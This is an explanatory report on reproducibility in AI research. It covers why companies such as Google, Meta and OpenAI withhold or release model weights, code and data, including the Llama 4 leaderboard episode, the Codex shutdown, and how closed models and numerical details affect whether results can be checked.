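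The terms of DeepMind's release forbid commercial use, so the rebuilds met a need that it did not. Science News reports that drug companies adopted OpenFold3 even before it was officially released. Five of them joined a project to train it on their private data while keeping that data secret from one another. DeepMind's release was still needed for checking its paper, even though the rebuilds served people who wanted a model they could use and change.

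### What partial release can solve

Google and Nature between them gave four kinds of reason for withholding materials: engineering, privacy, commerce and misuse. The engineering reason is the easiest to answer. If code depends on internal systems, authors can still publish it as it is. Haibe-Kains and colleagues also suggested adding a small worked example with artificial images or a public set of mammograms. Outsiders could then see what the program does, even though they couldn't repeat the full experiment.

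Privacy is a good reason to withhold mammograms but not code, which need not contain any patient's records. Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed releasing the model's predictions and the correct labels, so that others could redo the statistics. Where that is impossible, they wanted a few independent investigators to have access to the data. They also thought that Google could share the trained model and use differential privacy, techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. But developers usually apply these techniques during training, which often reduces the model's accuracy, so the model that Google could safely release might not be the one that produced the published results.

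Commercial reasons are harder to satisfy, because the material that outsiders need for a full check may be the product itself. A company can give academics its weights and still reserve commercial use, as DeepMind did. Wankowicz and colleagues would have seen some value even in an executable, a program that people can run but not easily read. Either way, the company's competitors cannot do the checking, though they may have the strongest motive to look for mistakes.

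When misuse is a concern, the best partial release depends on what others need to check. DeepMind could have let vetted scientists submit new molecules to its server, logged their requests, and refused suspicious ones. The scientists could then have tested the paper's central claim without DeepMind giving anyone the weights. When DeepMind does send out weights, it knows from its request form who received them, but it can't stop a recipient from passing on a copy.

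Google could have protected its breast-cancer program from rivals and attackers by hosting it and letting hospitals upload their own test images, but this would have put patients' privacy at greater risk because the hospitals would have had to send mammograms to Google. An independent body could instead hold the program and the images and report only the scores. The scores would show how well the program works on new patients, but to check the training, the body would also need Google's code, its missing settings and the original images.

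## Meta's reasons for releasing models, from OPT-175B to Muse

Google DeepMind held back AlphaFold 3's weights for six months after publishing its paper. By then Meta had been sharing the weights of its large language models with outsiders for two years, explaining its reasons with each release. At first its researchers made an argument close to Pineau's, that others need a model to do reproducible research. Later explanations, mostly from chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, were about competition, safety and the balance of power. In 2026 Meta launched a leading model without publishing its weights.

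### OPT-175B and its logbook

OpenAI announced GPT-3, the best-known large language model of its time, in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (weights), and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's paid service. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a model of the same size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that their main goal was to replicate GPT-3, and that they want to enable "reproducible and responsible research at scale".

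Zhang and colleagues' tests show how little outsiders could establish about GPT-3. They could not reproduce its published score on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark, through OpenAI's service, and suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. In another test, the models judged whether statements were racist or sexist. When the prompt included a few examples and asked for a yes or no, OPT-175B scored 0.759 and GPT-3 only 0.354, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues thought OPT-175B might have an advantage because it had learned from a lot of unmoderated online discussion. They also thought OpenAI's service might include safety controls that the model in the GPT-3 paper did not have. Anyone with GPT-3's weights could have tested for this by running the original model without the service.

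Meta let anyone download the smaller OPT models, which had up to 66 billion parameters. It offered OPT-175B on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence. Meta said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that this was the first release of a language system that size to include both the models and the code to train and use them. Pineau was one of the project's advisers on responsible conduct.

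Meta also published the logbook its engineers had kept during training. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they swapped out more than 100 machines. At times the model's error shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and carried on. They also tried a different optimizer, saw progress stall, and changed back. Zhang and colleagues say that papers generally omit such details, and admit that they could not test the effect of each change separately without far more computing power.

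An outsider with the code, the data and the same 992 processors still couldn't repeat this run exactly, because their machines would fail at different moments and they would have to make their own repairs. What the logbook allows is smaller checks. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, a paper from Meta about its next language model, used it to recalculate OPT-175B's carbon emissions. From the log they took 34 days of training on 992 processors, or 809,472 processor-hours. They assumed that each processor drew 400 watts and that the data centre used another 10%:

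809,472 h × 0.4 kW × 1.1 ≈ 356,000 kWh

356,000 kWh × 0.231 kg of CO₂ per kWh ≈ 82 tonnes

Zhang and colleagues had reported 75 tonnes, so the two figures roughly agree. Others at the same company did this check, but anyone with the log could have done it.

Meta also released OPT-175B to limit emissions. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 500 tonnes for GPT-3 and warn that repeated attempts to replicate models of this size would add to the total. They hoped to spare other groups from training their own. Two teams that study OPT-175B for bias know that they are testing the same weights, so their research on the finished model is easier to reproduce. But if everyone uses the released weights and nobody repeats the training, Meta's account of how it trained the model goes largely unchecked.

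Less than three months later, Meta (2022) reported that more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for OPT-175B and that it had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries. It screened every request by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional address and described their plans in detail. Many of the students in the Reproducibility Challenge would have struggled to provide earlier publications. Meta listed eleven kinds of project that applicants had proposed, from protein design to translation. None was a check on OPT-175B's published results, though Meta may have picked the most attractive examples.

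### LLaMA, for approved researchers and then for everyone

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its results took much less hardware to check than those of OPT-175B. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor, whereas Meta's code for OPT-175B used 16. Any laboratory with one such processor and the weights could re-run those benchmarks.

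Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that smaller models take less computing power to "test new approaches, validate others' work, and explore new use cases". Validation is only one of the three uses listed, and it concerns other people's work. Meta was offering LLaMA more as a tool for testing published research on language models than as a way for outsiders to test its own claims.

Touvron and colleagues nevertheless described their training data, all of it public, giving each source's share and how they had filtered it. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, made up 67%, and a second collection of web pages 15%. GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, and the rest came from scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Meta didn't publish the assembled data or the training code, but the description was detailed enough for Together, an AI company, to build and publish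 its own version of the data, RedPajama, that April. Repeating the training was harder, because the largest model had taken 2,048 processors about 21 days.

Meta planned to approve researchers' access to LLaMA case by case under a non-commercial licence, as it had with OPT-175B. Within a week somebody had posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Anyone could then download them without Meta's approval, which made LLaMA easier to check than Meta had intended. But Meta could no longer restrict access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

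Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was not yet using LLaMA in its products, and quoted Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, as saying that the company was "committed to this open model of research".

### Llama 2 and its undisclosed data

Five months later, in July 2023, Meta dropped most of the restrictions and released Llama 2 to the public for both research and commercial use. It published models of three sizes and held back a fourth because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

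Fine-tuning is further training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) write that this step is "often not transparent or easily reproducible" in products such as ChatGPT, and that this holds back research on making models behave as people want. They hoped their own detailed account would enable others to reproduce fine-tuned models.

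The Llama 2 paper discloses much less about pretraining, the earlier and larger stage of training. The LLaMA paper had listed its data sources and their percentages, but the Llama 2 paper describes the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, with nothing from Meta's own products. The paper that most directly discusses reproducing Meta's methods therefore gave outsiders a recipe for fine-tuning but not enough information to rebuild the pretraining data set.

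The paper also shows how released weights can be useful. Touvron and colleagues ran the benchmarks themselves on two rival open-weight families, Falcon and MPT, and where their score differed from a published one, they used the higher. This guards against the weak baselines that the organisers of the Reproducibility Challenge had warned about. For GPT-4 and Google's PaLM models, they copied the owners' published scores.

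Most of the reasons they gave for the release have little to do with checking results. They argued that openness spreads expertise beyond the big technology companies, lets small businesses build on the models, and brings in more people to find and fix risks. They also repeated the environmental argument that other companies would not have to do the same training again.

### Zuckerberg's letters of 2024 and 2025

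In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, to accompany Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. "Open source" in his letters means what this report calls open-weight. He argued that developers want models they can adapt and run themselves, without depending on one supplier. He said Meta wanted a wide range of tools to develop around Llama, so that it would never have to build on a competitor's closed system. He added that Meta could afford to release its models because selling access to them was not its business.

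Zuckerberg argued in the letter that open models should be safer because they are more transparent and outsiders can scrutinise them widely, and that anyone can test for themselves whether a model is capable of serious harm. He did not mention reproducing Meta's published results. People can question Llama to find out whether it will help a criminal, but its answers would not test Meta's account of how it trained the model.

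The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters had a simpler explanation for the letter. They thought Meta had entered the AI race late and hoped to disrupt it by giving away a powerful model. This fits what Zuckerberg said about not wanting to depend on competitors. A company can release a model for commercial reasons and still let others check it.

Zuckerberg's next letter on the subject, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* of 30 July 2025, was much shorter and mentioned open source only once. He wrote that Meta wanted everybody to have a personal AI far more capable than people. He wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He mentioned neither reproducibility nor scrutiny.

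Nolan (2025), in Fortune's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. The lack of any mention of reproducibility is weak evidence on its own, because few chief executives would discuss it in a statement of their company's ambitions. Zuckerberg's change on safety is stronger evidence, since he gave safety as one of his main reasons to publish weights in 2024 and as the reason to hesitate in 2025.

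### Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and the letter of August 2026

Meta's next flagship model fit Nolan's reading. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, its first model under Alexandr Wang, who leads its new Superintelligence Labs (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). Meta did not publish the weights, so outsiders had no access to them, just as Zhang and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's.

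On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a third letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, which the trade publication PPC Land analysed. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", but did not give the models' names, sizes or licences. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, the same day, according to *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

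Zuckerberg uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in the letter. He argues that no single superintelligence could be safe for everyone, because people's values conflict, and that the remedy is to spread the technology widely. He also argues that open systems have proved more secure because more people can find and fix their weaknesses. This is an argument for outside inspection, though the inspection he has in mind is for security holes.

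Zuckerberg also mentioned scrutiny in discussing alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to. He wrote that once billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" their personal agents, the problem will be solved as far as individuals' interests are concerned. Users would notice many kinds of failure, but they could not notice one that appears only across thousands of conversations, such as a slight bias in an agent's advice about which products to buy. They would also learn nothing about how the agent was trained.

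He also proposed that AI companies give governments intermediate checkpoints of new models to review while training is under way. Independent scientists could use these checkpoints to test Meta's claims only if a government passed them on.

### The reasons side by side

| Release or letter | What outsiders received | Who could have it | Main reasons given | Was checking among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
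| OPT-175B, May 2022 | weights, training code, logbook | approved researchers; anyone for the smaller models | reproducible research, study of risks, lower emissions | yes |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | weights, list of data sources | approved researchers, then anyone after the leak | wider access for researchers with little computing power | yes, for other people's work |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | weights, detailed account of fine-tuning | the public, including businesses | safety research, spreading expertise, helping small firms | yes, for fine-tuning |
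| Letter of July 2024, with Llama 3.1 | weights | the public, including businesses | independence from rivals, benefits for developers, safety | only testing for harm |
| Letter of July 2025 | nothing new | not applicable | sharing benefits, with caution about safety | no |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | use through Meta's services | users of those services | no weights to justify | no |
| Letter of August 2026, with Muse Glimmer | weights of Muse Glimmer | the public | balance of power, security | only finding security flaws and observing agents |

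The middle columns show that access widened over two years while Meta disclosed less technical information. OPT-175B came with the most information and the strictest screening of applicants. Llama 2 was available to almost anyone, but Meta disclosed less about how it was made.

### When a lead becomes valuable

In 2024, Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that openness made FAIR's research more rigorous, helped with recruitment, and did Meta little harm because its products did not depend on secret methods. She added that publishing a method didn't stop Meta from using it, and that knowledge about AI spread very quickly in any case. Her interviewer, Sam Ransbotham, compared the point about rigor to computer security, where anyone can design a lock that they can't pick themselves, so the test is whether somebody else can.

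By August 2026 Zuckerberg had drawn the opposite conclusion to Pineau's from how quickly methods spread. According to PPC Land, he wrote that others copy innovations "within months", and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. Pineau's reasoning suggests that a company may as well publish a method that will leak out in a few months anyway. But if most of the profit comes in those months, the company should keep the method secret until they are over.

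Some of Pineau's premise still holds. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026, and a rival that downloaded Muse Spark would not gain Facebook's users. But Zuckerberg now says Meta is building a personal agent, and an agent's quality depends heavily on its model. His letter also mentions an auction for paid computing, which means charging some people for use. Meta's capital spending reached $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier, and most companies that spend that much on a product want to keep it from competitors for a while.

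Pineau's other two reasons still hold when releasing a model would hurt Meta's business, but Meta then has to weigh them against that harm. It could keep some of the benefit by publishing the weights a few months late, after the model has lost its lead. This would be enough for most verification, because a benchmark score is just as easy to check later, as long as Meta publishes the same model that earned it. Meta could also publish weaker models and keep the best one private. That wouldn't help anyone check claims about the best one, and the researchers working on it would no longer expect the scrutiny that Pineau thought had raised their standards.

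### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Openness helped outsiders catch a lapse at Meta, though it did not prevent it. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 and advertised that one version, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the ranking.

Meta's leaderboard entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download, and Meta mentioned this only in the small print. Once researchers had the public weights, they noticed that the two versions answered differently. The Arena's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected of companies, and that Meta should have made the difference clearer. They then added the public version to the ranking, where TechCrunch reported that it came 32nd.

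*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let some large companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each one's rating up or down by 10 points, the highest-scoring one would land about 20 points above its true level on average, by luck alone. Pineau had made the same point in 2018 with her plot of the best three runs out of ten. The paper added that the Arena began as an academic project and that its problems may have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large companies. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

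Some people also claimed that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests, which would have made its scores meaningless. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied it. Outsiders could settle the leaderboard question by using the released weights to run the public version beside the entry, but they could not settle this one because Meta had not released the training data. They could test the model for signs that it had memorised particular questions, but finding none would not prove that it hadn't been trained on them.

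The episode gives mixed support to Pineau's claim about rigour. The team knew that the weights would be public and still advertised the result of a different version. But if Meta had kept Llama 4 closed, the Arena entry would have been the only version anyone could test, and the difference would probably have stayed hidden.

### Did Meta abandon the argument?

Pineau announced that she was leaving Meta days before the Llama 4 release. That July, the month of Zuckerberg's second letter, Meta let Papers with Code close. Its founders, Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic, had both co-written the Llama 2 paper. Hugging Face opened a page of popular papers, with links to their code, as a partial replacement. Even together with the omission of reproducibility from the 2025 letter and the closed release of Muse Spark, these events don't necessarily mean that Meta had given up on reproducibility.

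The order of events is weak evidence of what caused them. Pineau did not say that she left over openness, and a company may close an ageing website because nobody wants to maintain it. The documents are also hard to compare, because the strongest statements about reproducibility come from researchers writing papers and the weakest from a chief executive writing about the future. If Zuckerberg had written a letter about OPT-175B in 2022, it might not have mentioned reproducible research either.

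Meta's argument from reproducibility gets weaker even when only its papers are compared. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues published their code and logbook so that others could see how Meta had trained OPT-175B. A year later the Llama 2 paper gave that kind of detail only for fine-tuning. Zuckerberg still strongly supported open models throughout this time, and nobody at Meta was yet talking about being careful with superintelligence. Meta began to withhold what outsiders needed to check its training well before it began to withhold weights.

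One possible reason is that responsibility for the flagship models moved away from Meta's researchers. Researchers at Meta AI, which included FAIR, wrote the OPT and LLaMA papers. The Llama 2 paper came from GenAI, a group Meta had set up to turn the technology into products, and Muse came from a third group, the Superintelligence Labs. The verification argument was strongest among researchers who answered to other researchers.

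FAIR itself continued to publish. In late 2026 it held a two-day summit on open-source AI for science at Meta's headquarters, with guests from universities, hospitals and industry. Meta announced there that it would expand a project that pays researchers to record brain activity and share the data openly, raising its target from 15,000 hours to 25,000. It released a faster version of UMA, a model that simulates how atoms behave. It also presented ATLAS, a library of more than 45,000 mathematical definitions and results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

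This supports a second reading, that Meta has kept its old policy for scientific work and makes an exception for the models it competes with. This reading better describes what Meta releases but is less accurate about why, because Meta's account of the summit is about helping scientists "build on one another's work". Meta mentions checking only in connection with Lean, where the appeal is that mathematicians needn't check a proof again once a computer has verified it.

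Meta's scientific models are nevertheless easier to verify than its chatbots. Meta and two universities reported that its UMA models could identify many of the crystal forms of drug molecules without extra training data. The crystal form affects how a pill dissolves, so chemists measure it in the laboratory. Anyone with the model and a set of measured crystals can compare its predictions with the measurements, whatever Meta's reason for releasing it.

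## The withdrawal of OpenAI's Codex and the case for open weights in research

Researchers who experiment on a closed model depend on its owner to keep running it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of its Codex models three days' notice that it would stop running them, and advocates of open-weight models in research still cite the episode. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of Llama 2, by contrast, can keep them whatever Meta does.

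### Three days' notice

In August 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a system for turning ordinary language into computer code (OpenAI, 2021). It was a version of GPT-3 with further training on programs, and customers could use it free during its beta. (OpenAI has since given the same name to a coding agent.) Researchers used the strongest version, code-davinci-002, for much more than programming. Willison (2023), in *21st March 2023*, attributed this partly to the price.

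On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed customers that it would shut down all four Codex models that Thursday. Customers copied the email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI explained that its newer GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding, and it urged everyone to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It added that Codex had only been a free, limited beta.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a poor substitute for Codex in an experiment already under way. One forum user had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), which fitted within Codex's limit of about 8,000 but not GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4,096. GPT-3.5 Turbo also required prompts to be formatted as a conversation. According to *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, code-davinci-002 was the base model of GPT-3.5, the version before fine-tuning. Prompts that worked well on one model could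 easily fail on the other.

jkronand (2023), a Twitter user, had been writing a tutorial that combined recent papers on prompting to get high scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The notebook ran on code-davinci-002. So, jkronand wrote, did all the papers in the field over the past year or so, and their results were now much harder to reproduce. One reply was that academics should never have relied on somebody else's closed service.

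The usual estimate that the withdrawal affected nearly a hundred papers comes from *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on AI Snake Oil. They searched the abstracts of computer-science preprints written after August 2021 for the word "Codex" and found 96. They thought this was probably an undercount because it left out drafts and papers published only elsewhere. But some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without running experiments on it, so the true number could be lower or higher. They also wrote of "hundreds" of papers becoming irreproducible, which their search does not support.

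Outsiders could no longer re-run the experiments in those papers, but they could still try the methods on another model. If a way of wording prompts raised Codex's maths scores, it might raise another model's scores too, which would support the claim that the method works generally. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that if it didn't, nobody could tell whether the original paper was wrong or the result differed because the models did.

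### What OpenAI restored

OpenAI partly reversed its decision to withdraw Codex within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company had not realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who got access. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that OpenAI had not explained who counted as a researcher and had promised access only "for a limited period of time".

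The Codex model code-davinci-002 stayed in service after its official shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June, more than two months later. OpenAI then set a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, let customers who had already set up code-davinci-002 keep it until the middle of 2024. Two copies of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* give different dates, 14 June and 5 July. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, overlooks these extensions when writing that the withdrawal left no researcher able to use Codex. But the extensions only delayed the loss, and did little for a reader who wanted to check a Codex paper in 2025.

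OpenAI has given much longer notice since. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

| Models | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| Older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |

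OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing its main models and three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models.

Kapoor and Narayanan warned in 2023 that OpenAI would keep fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ended up lasting three years, but from January 2024 only existing users could access it, so newcomers could not use it to check published results.

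Six months' notice gives a company time to move its software to another model, but somebody who doubts a published result needs the old model itself. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 during the NeurIPS 2026 conference, so visitors to the last poster sessions may read about experiments they can no longer re-run. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* now offers up to $1,000 of credit, but researchers can spend it only on publicly available models, so it won't help them repeat those experiments.

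### Three problems with closed models

The simplest way a closed model can undermine research is by being retired. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models can also undermine research while they remain available.

The first, which they call the versioning problem, is that the model behind a name can change. Companies regularly update their chatbots, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that a model became better or worse at mathematics. If a model starts to favour "no" on yes-or-no questions, its score will change greatly on a list that contains many primes. A paper that reported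 the March score under the name "GPT-4" would still have misled anyone who used the model in June.

Another difficulty is what Michaelov and colleagues call credit assignment, or working out which part of a system produced a result. A chatbot is usually a language model inside a larger system, which may include hidden instructions from the company, safety filters, web search and other programs. Suppose one chatbot answers 95% of a set of long multiplications correctly and another answers 70%. The first may contain a better language model, or it may be passing the problems to a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which access to a calculator improved a language model's arithmetic. Meta's researchers had the same difficulty interpreting GPT-3's low score at recognising hateful statements.

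The third is information restriction. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but a chatbot's user sees only the selected token. Michaelov and colleagues use a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most likely word.

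Suppose a language model gives "clothes" a 30% probability of being the next word, "leaves" 0.4% and "water" 0.01%. A researcher who has these probabilities can see that the model rates "leaves" 40 times as likely as "water". A researcher who has only the text would see "leaves" about once in 250 attempts and "water" about once in 10,000, and perhaps never, because many systems discard unlikely tokens before picking one. Asking the chatbot which word is more sensible instead tests how well the model answers questions about language. Researchers also can't examine the calculations inside the model through a chatbot.

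Some companies give customers who use a model through its programming interface the probabilities of a few of the likeliest tokens, and these customers can often choose a dated version of the model. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model more narrowly than most researchers would, as a system that takes in text and returns only text, like ChatGPT in a browser. Their criticisms therefore apply less strongly to an experiment that uses a dated version through the programming interface, at least until the company retires that version. They reply that the extra information doesn't generally solve the problems, and that they know of no company that both lets users fix the exact version and guarantees that it will remain available.

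### Which studies need the weights

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. Michaelov and colleagues sort research into six aims:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | yes | yes |
| Produce an answer that people can check for themselves | yes | yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | only if its version stays fixed | yes |
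| Compare models | only if versions stay fixed and the model can be told apart from the system around it | yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | only if all three problems are solved | yes |
| Explain its behaviour from its internal workings | no | sometimes |

A closed model is enough for the first two aims because it has to produce the result only once. If a chatbot helps a mathematician find a proof, others can still check the proof after the company shuts the chatbot down. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a program that Codex wrote in 2022 can test whether it works.

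The next three aims involve predicting that the model will behave the same way again, and a closed model can change before anyone tests the prediction. Michaelov and colleagues allow a little more in their text than in the table. They accept that researchers could compare closed models as complete commercial products if the versions stayed fixed and the researchers didn't claim to know why one did better. Such a comparison may be enough for a consumer group that wants to know which chatbot gives safer medical advice.

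Open weights are sometimes not enough to explain a model's behavior, because the explanation may lie in the training data. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of fully open models.

### Same weights, different answers

Publishing the weights fixes the numbers in the model, but two people who run them can still get different answers. To choose each token, the computer calculates a score for every candidate by adding up a very large number of products. It can store only so many digits, so it rounds as it goes, and the total then depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example:

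(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

Computers keep more digits than this, so the differences are much smaller. But graphics processors split each calculation into parts processed at the same time, and the split depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling. Companies that host models usually process several customers' requests in one batch, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

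These differences rarely matter when one token scores far above the others. When two are almost tied, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, when the program always chooses the highest-scoring token. If rounding changed the choice at one token in a thousand, a one-token answer would stay the same 99.9% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer would do so only 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% of the time. Results on multiple-choice tests should therefore vary less than results on tasks that need a long chain of reasoning.

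If rounding makes some answers wrong and corrects about as many others, the average score on a large benchmark will barely change. Researchers can measure the effect by running the benchmark several times and reporting the spread of scores, much as reinforcement-learning researchers should do with random seeds.

The effects of lower numerical precision are harder to average out. Hosting companies often round a model's weights to save memory, for example from 16 bits each to 8, which cuts the number of values each weight can take from 65,536 to 256. Because a host uses the same rounded weights for every question, any loss of accuracy will recur in every run. Michaelov and colleagues call such details a substantial source of irreproducibility and ask researchers to report their hardware and software.

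Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, shows how easily these details can vary within a single study. Hung tested how accurately four models answer questions about AI policy in 227 countries, and chose open-weight models so that others could repeat the work. But the study ran them through hosting companies, at a temperature of zero, and collected 35,880 responses:

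- **Llama 4 Maverick** ran through one service, except for some early questions that went to another host's 8-bit copy.
- **Qwen3**, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran at 8 bits, and some questions went to a second copy on the same host. Hung describes the two copies as having the same weights. But the second copy's label includes "2507", which looks like July 2025, whereas Hung had selected a model released that April, so they may have been different versions.
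- **Mistral Large 3** ran under a name ending in "latest". Hung recorded which version this meant at the time, which is fortunate, because the name will probably point to a newer model later.

Michaelov and colleagues say that hosting solves the versioning problem, but Hung's study suggests this is true only if researchers choose a particular version and the host keeps serving it. Hung calls the four models suitable for ordinary university computers, but the largest has 675 billion weights, which take up 675 gigabytes even at one byte each, so a researcher might understandably rent access instead.

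Hung's readers are still better off than readers of the Codex papers because the weights are open. If they suspect that an 8-bit copy distorted the results, they can download the model and ask it the same questions at full precision. Researchers without enough computing power can use publicly funded services in the United States and Europe, which run widely used open-weight models and let users inspect their internal calculations.

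*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that changing only a prompt's formatting can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, but it means that a team needs the exact prompts as well as the weights to repeat an experiment.

Unfair baselines are also possible with any kind of model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. The replicators found that the papers had greatly understated the original models' scores, and the improvements disappeared when they corrected this.

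### Why researchers still study closed models

Research on how AI affects people has to study the models they use, and many people use closed models every day. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives women and men different career advice can't find out by testing Llama. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and compare such research to earlier work on gender bias in Google Translate, also a closed product. Even a result that applies only to one week's version of a model can reveal a harm the company should fix.

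Closed models are also often the most capable. Michaelov and colleagues accept using one as an unstable upper limit, to show how far a system can outperform an open model. They advise against choosing a closed model for its reported performance alone, because outsiders can't properly check the comparison.

This advice works less well for studies of what AI can't yet do. If three open-weight models all fail to find a security hole in a program, a stronger closed model might still find it. A researcher who wants to claim that no current system can do so has to test the strongest ones, including closed models, and report the versions and dates. The result may be impossible to reproduce a year later, but it will still have helped people decide how to protect their software that year.

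Many other studies don't need the most capable model. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and test whether they are good enough for the task. For example, a sociologist who wants to sort 50,000 newspaper articles by tone could label 500 by hand and see how often a small model gives the same labels. If the labels match often enough, a stronger model would add little, and other sociologists could repeat the sorting on their own computers for years. Running the model locally also means researchers don't have to send confidential material, such as interview transcripts, to an AI company.

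A study can also depend on a closed model for its scoring. Researchers often use one model to grade the answers of another, because human grading is slow and expensive. Blankvoort points out that many of these graders are closed. If a company retires the grader, outsiders can't reproduce the scores even if every model in the test has open weights. They could use a new grader, but they would have to regrade all the old answers, which is possible only if the original researchers saved them.

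### What conferences ask for

Conferences have few rules about the use of closed models in research. The exception Michaelov and colleagues know of is ACL Rolling Review, which tells reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models. This protects authors who can't afford such a comparison or doubt it would be reliable, but it doesn't discourage authors from using closed models.

Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to go further and treat failure to address the three problems as valid grounds for rejecting a paper that draws conclusions from closed models. They offer a sample checklist that conferences could adopt. Earlier checklists seem to have changed code sharing very little, so a checklist alone might not persuade many authors to switch models, but it could get them to state the version and date.

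Baltes and colleagues propose a compromise in their guidelines for software engineering research, which ask authors to include an open model as a baseline even if the paper is mainly about a closed one. Suppose a tool for finding bugs succeeds on 70% of test programs with GPT-5 and 62% with an open-weight model. After OpenAI retires that version of GPT-5, nobody can re-run the GPT-5 experiment. But an outsider who repeats the experiment with the open-weight model and gets about 62% will know that the prompts, test programs and scoring work as described.

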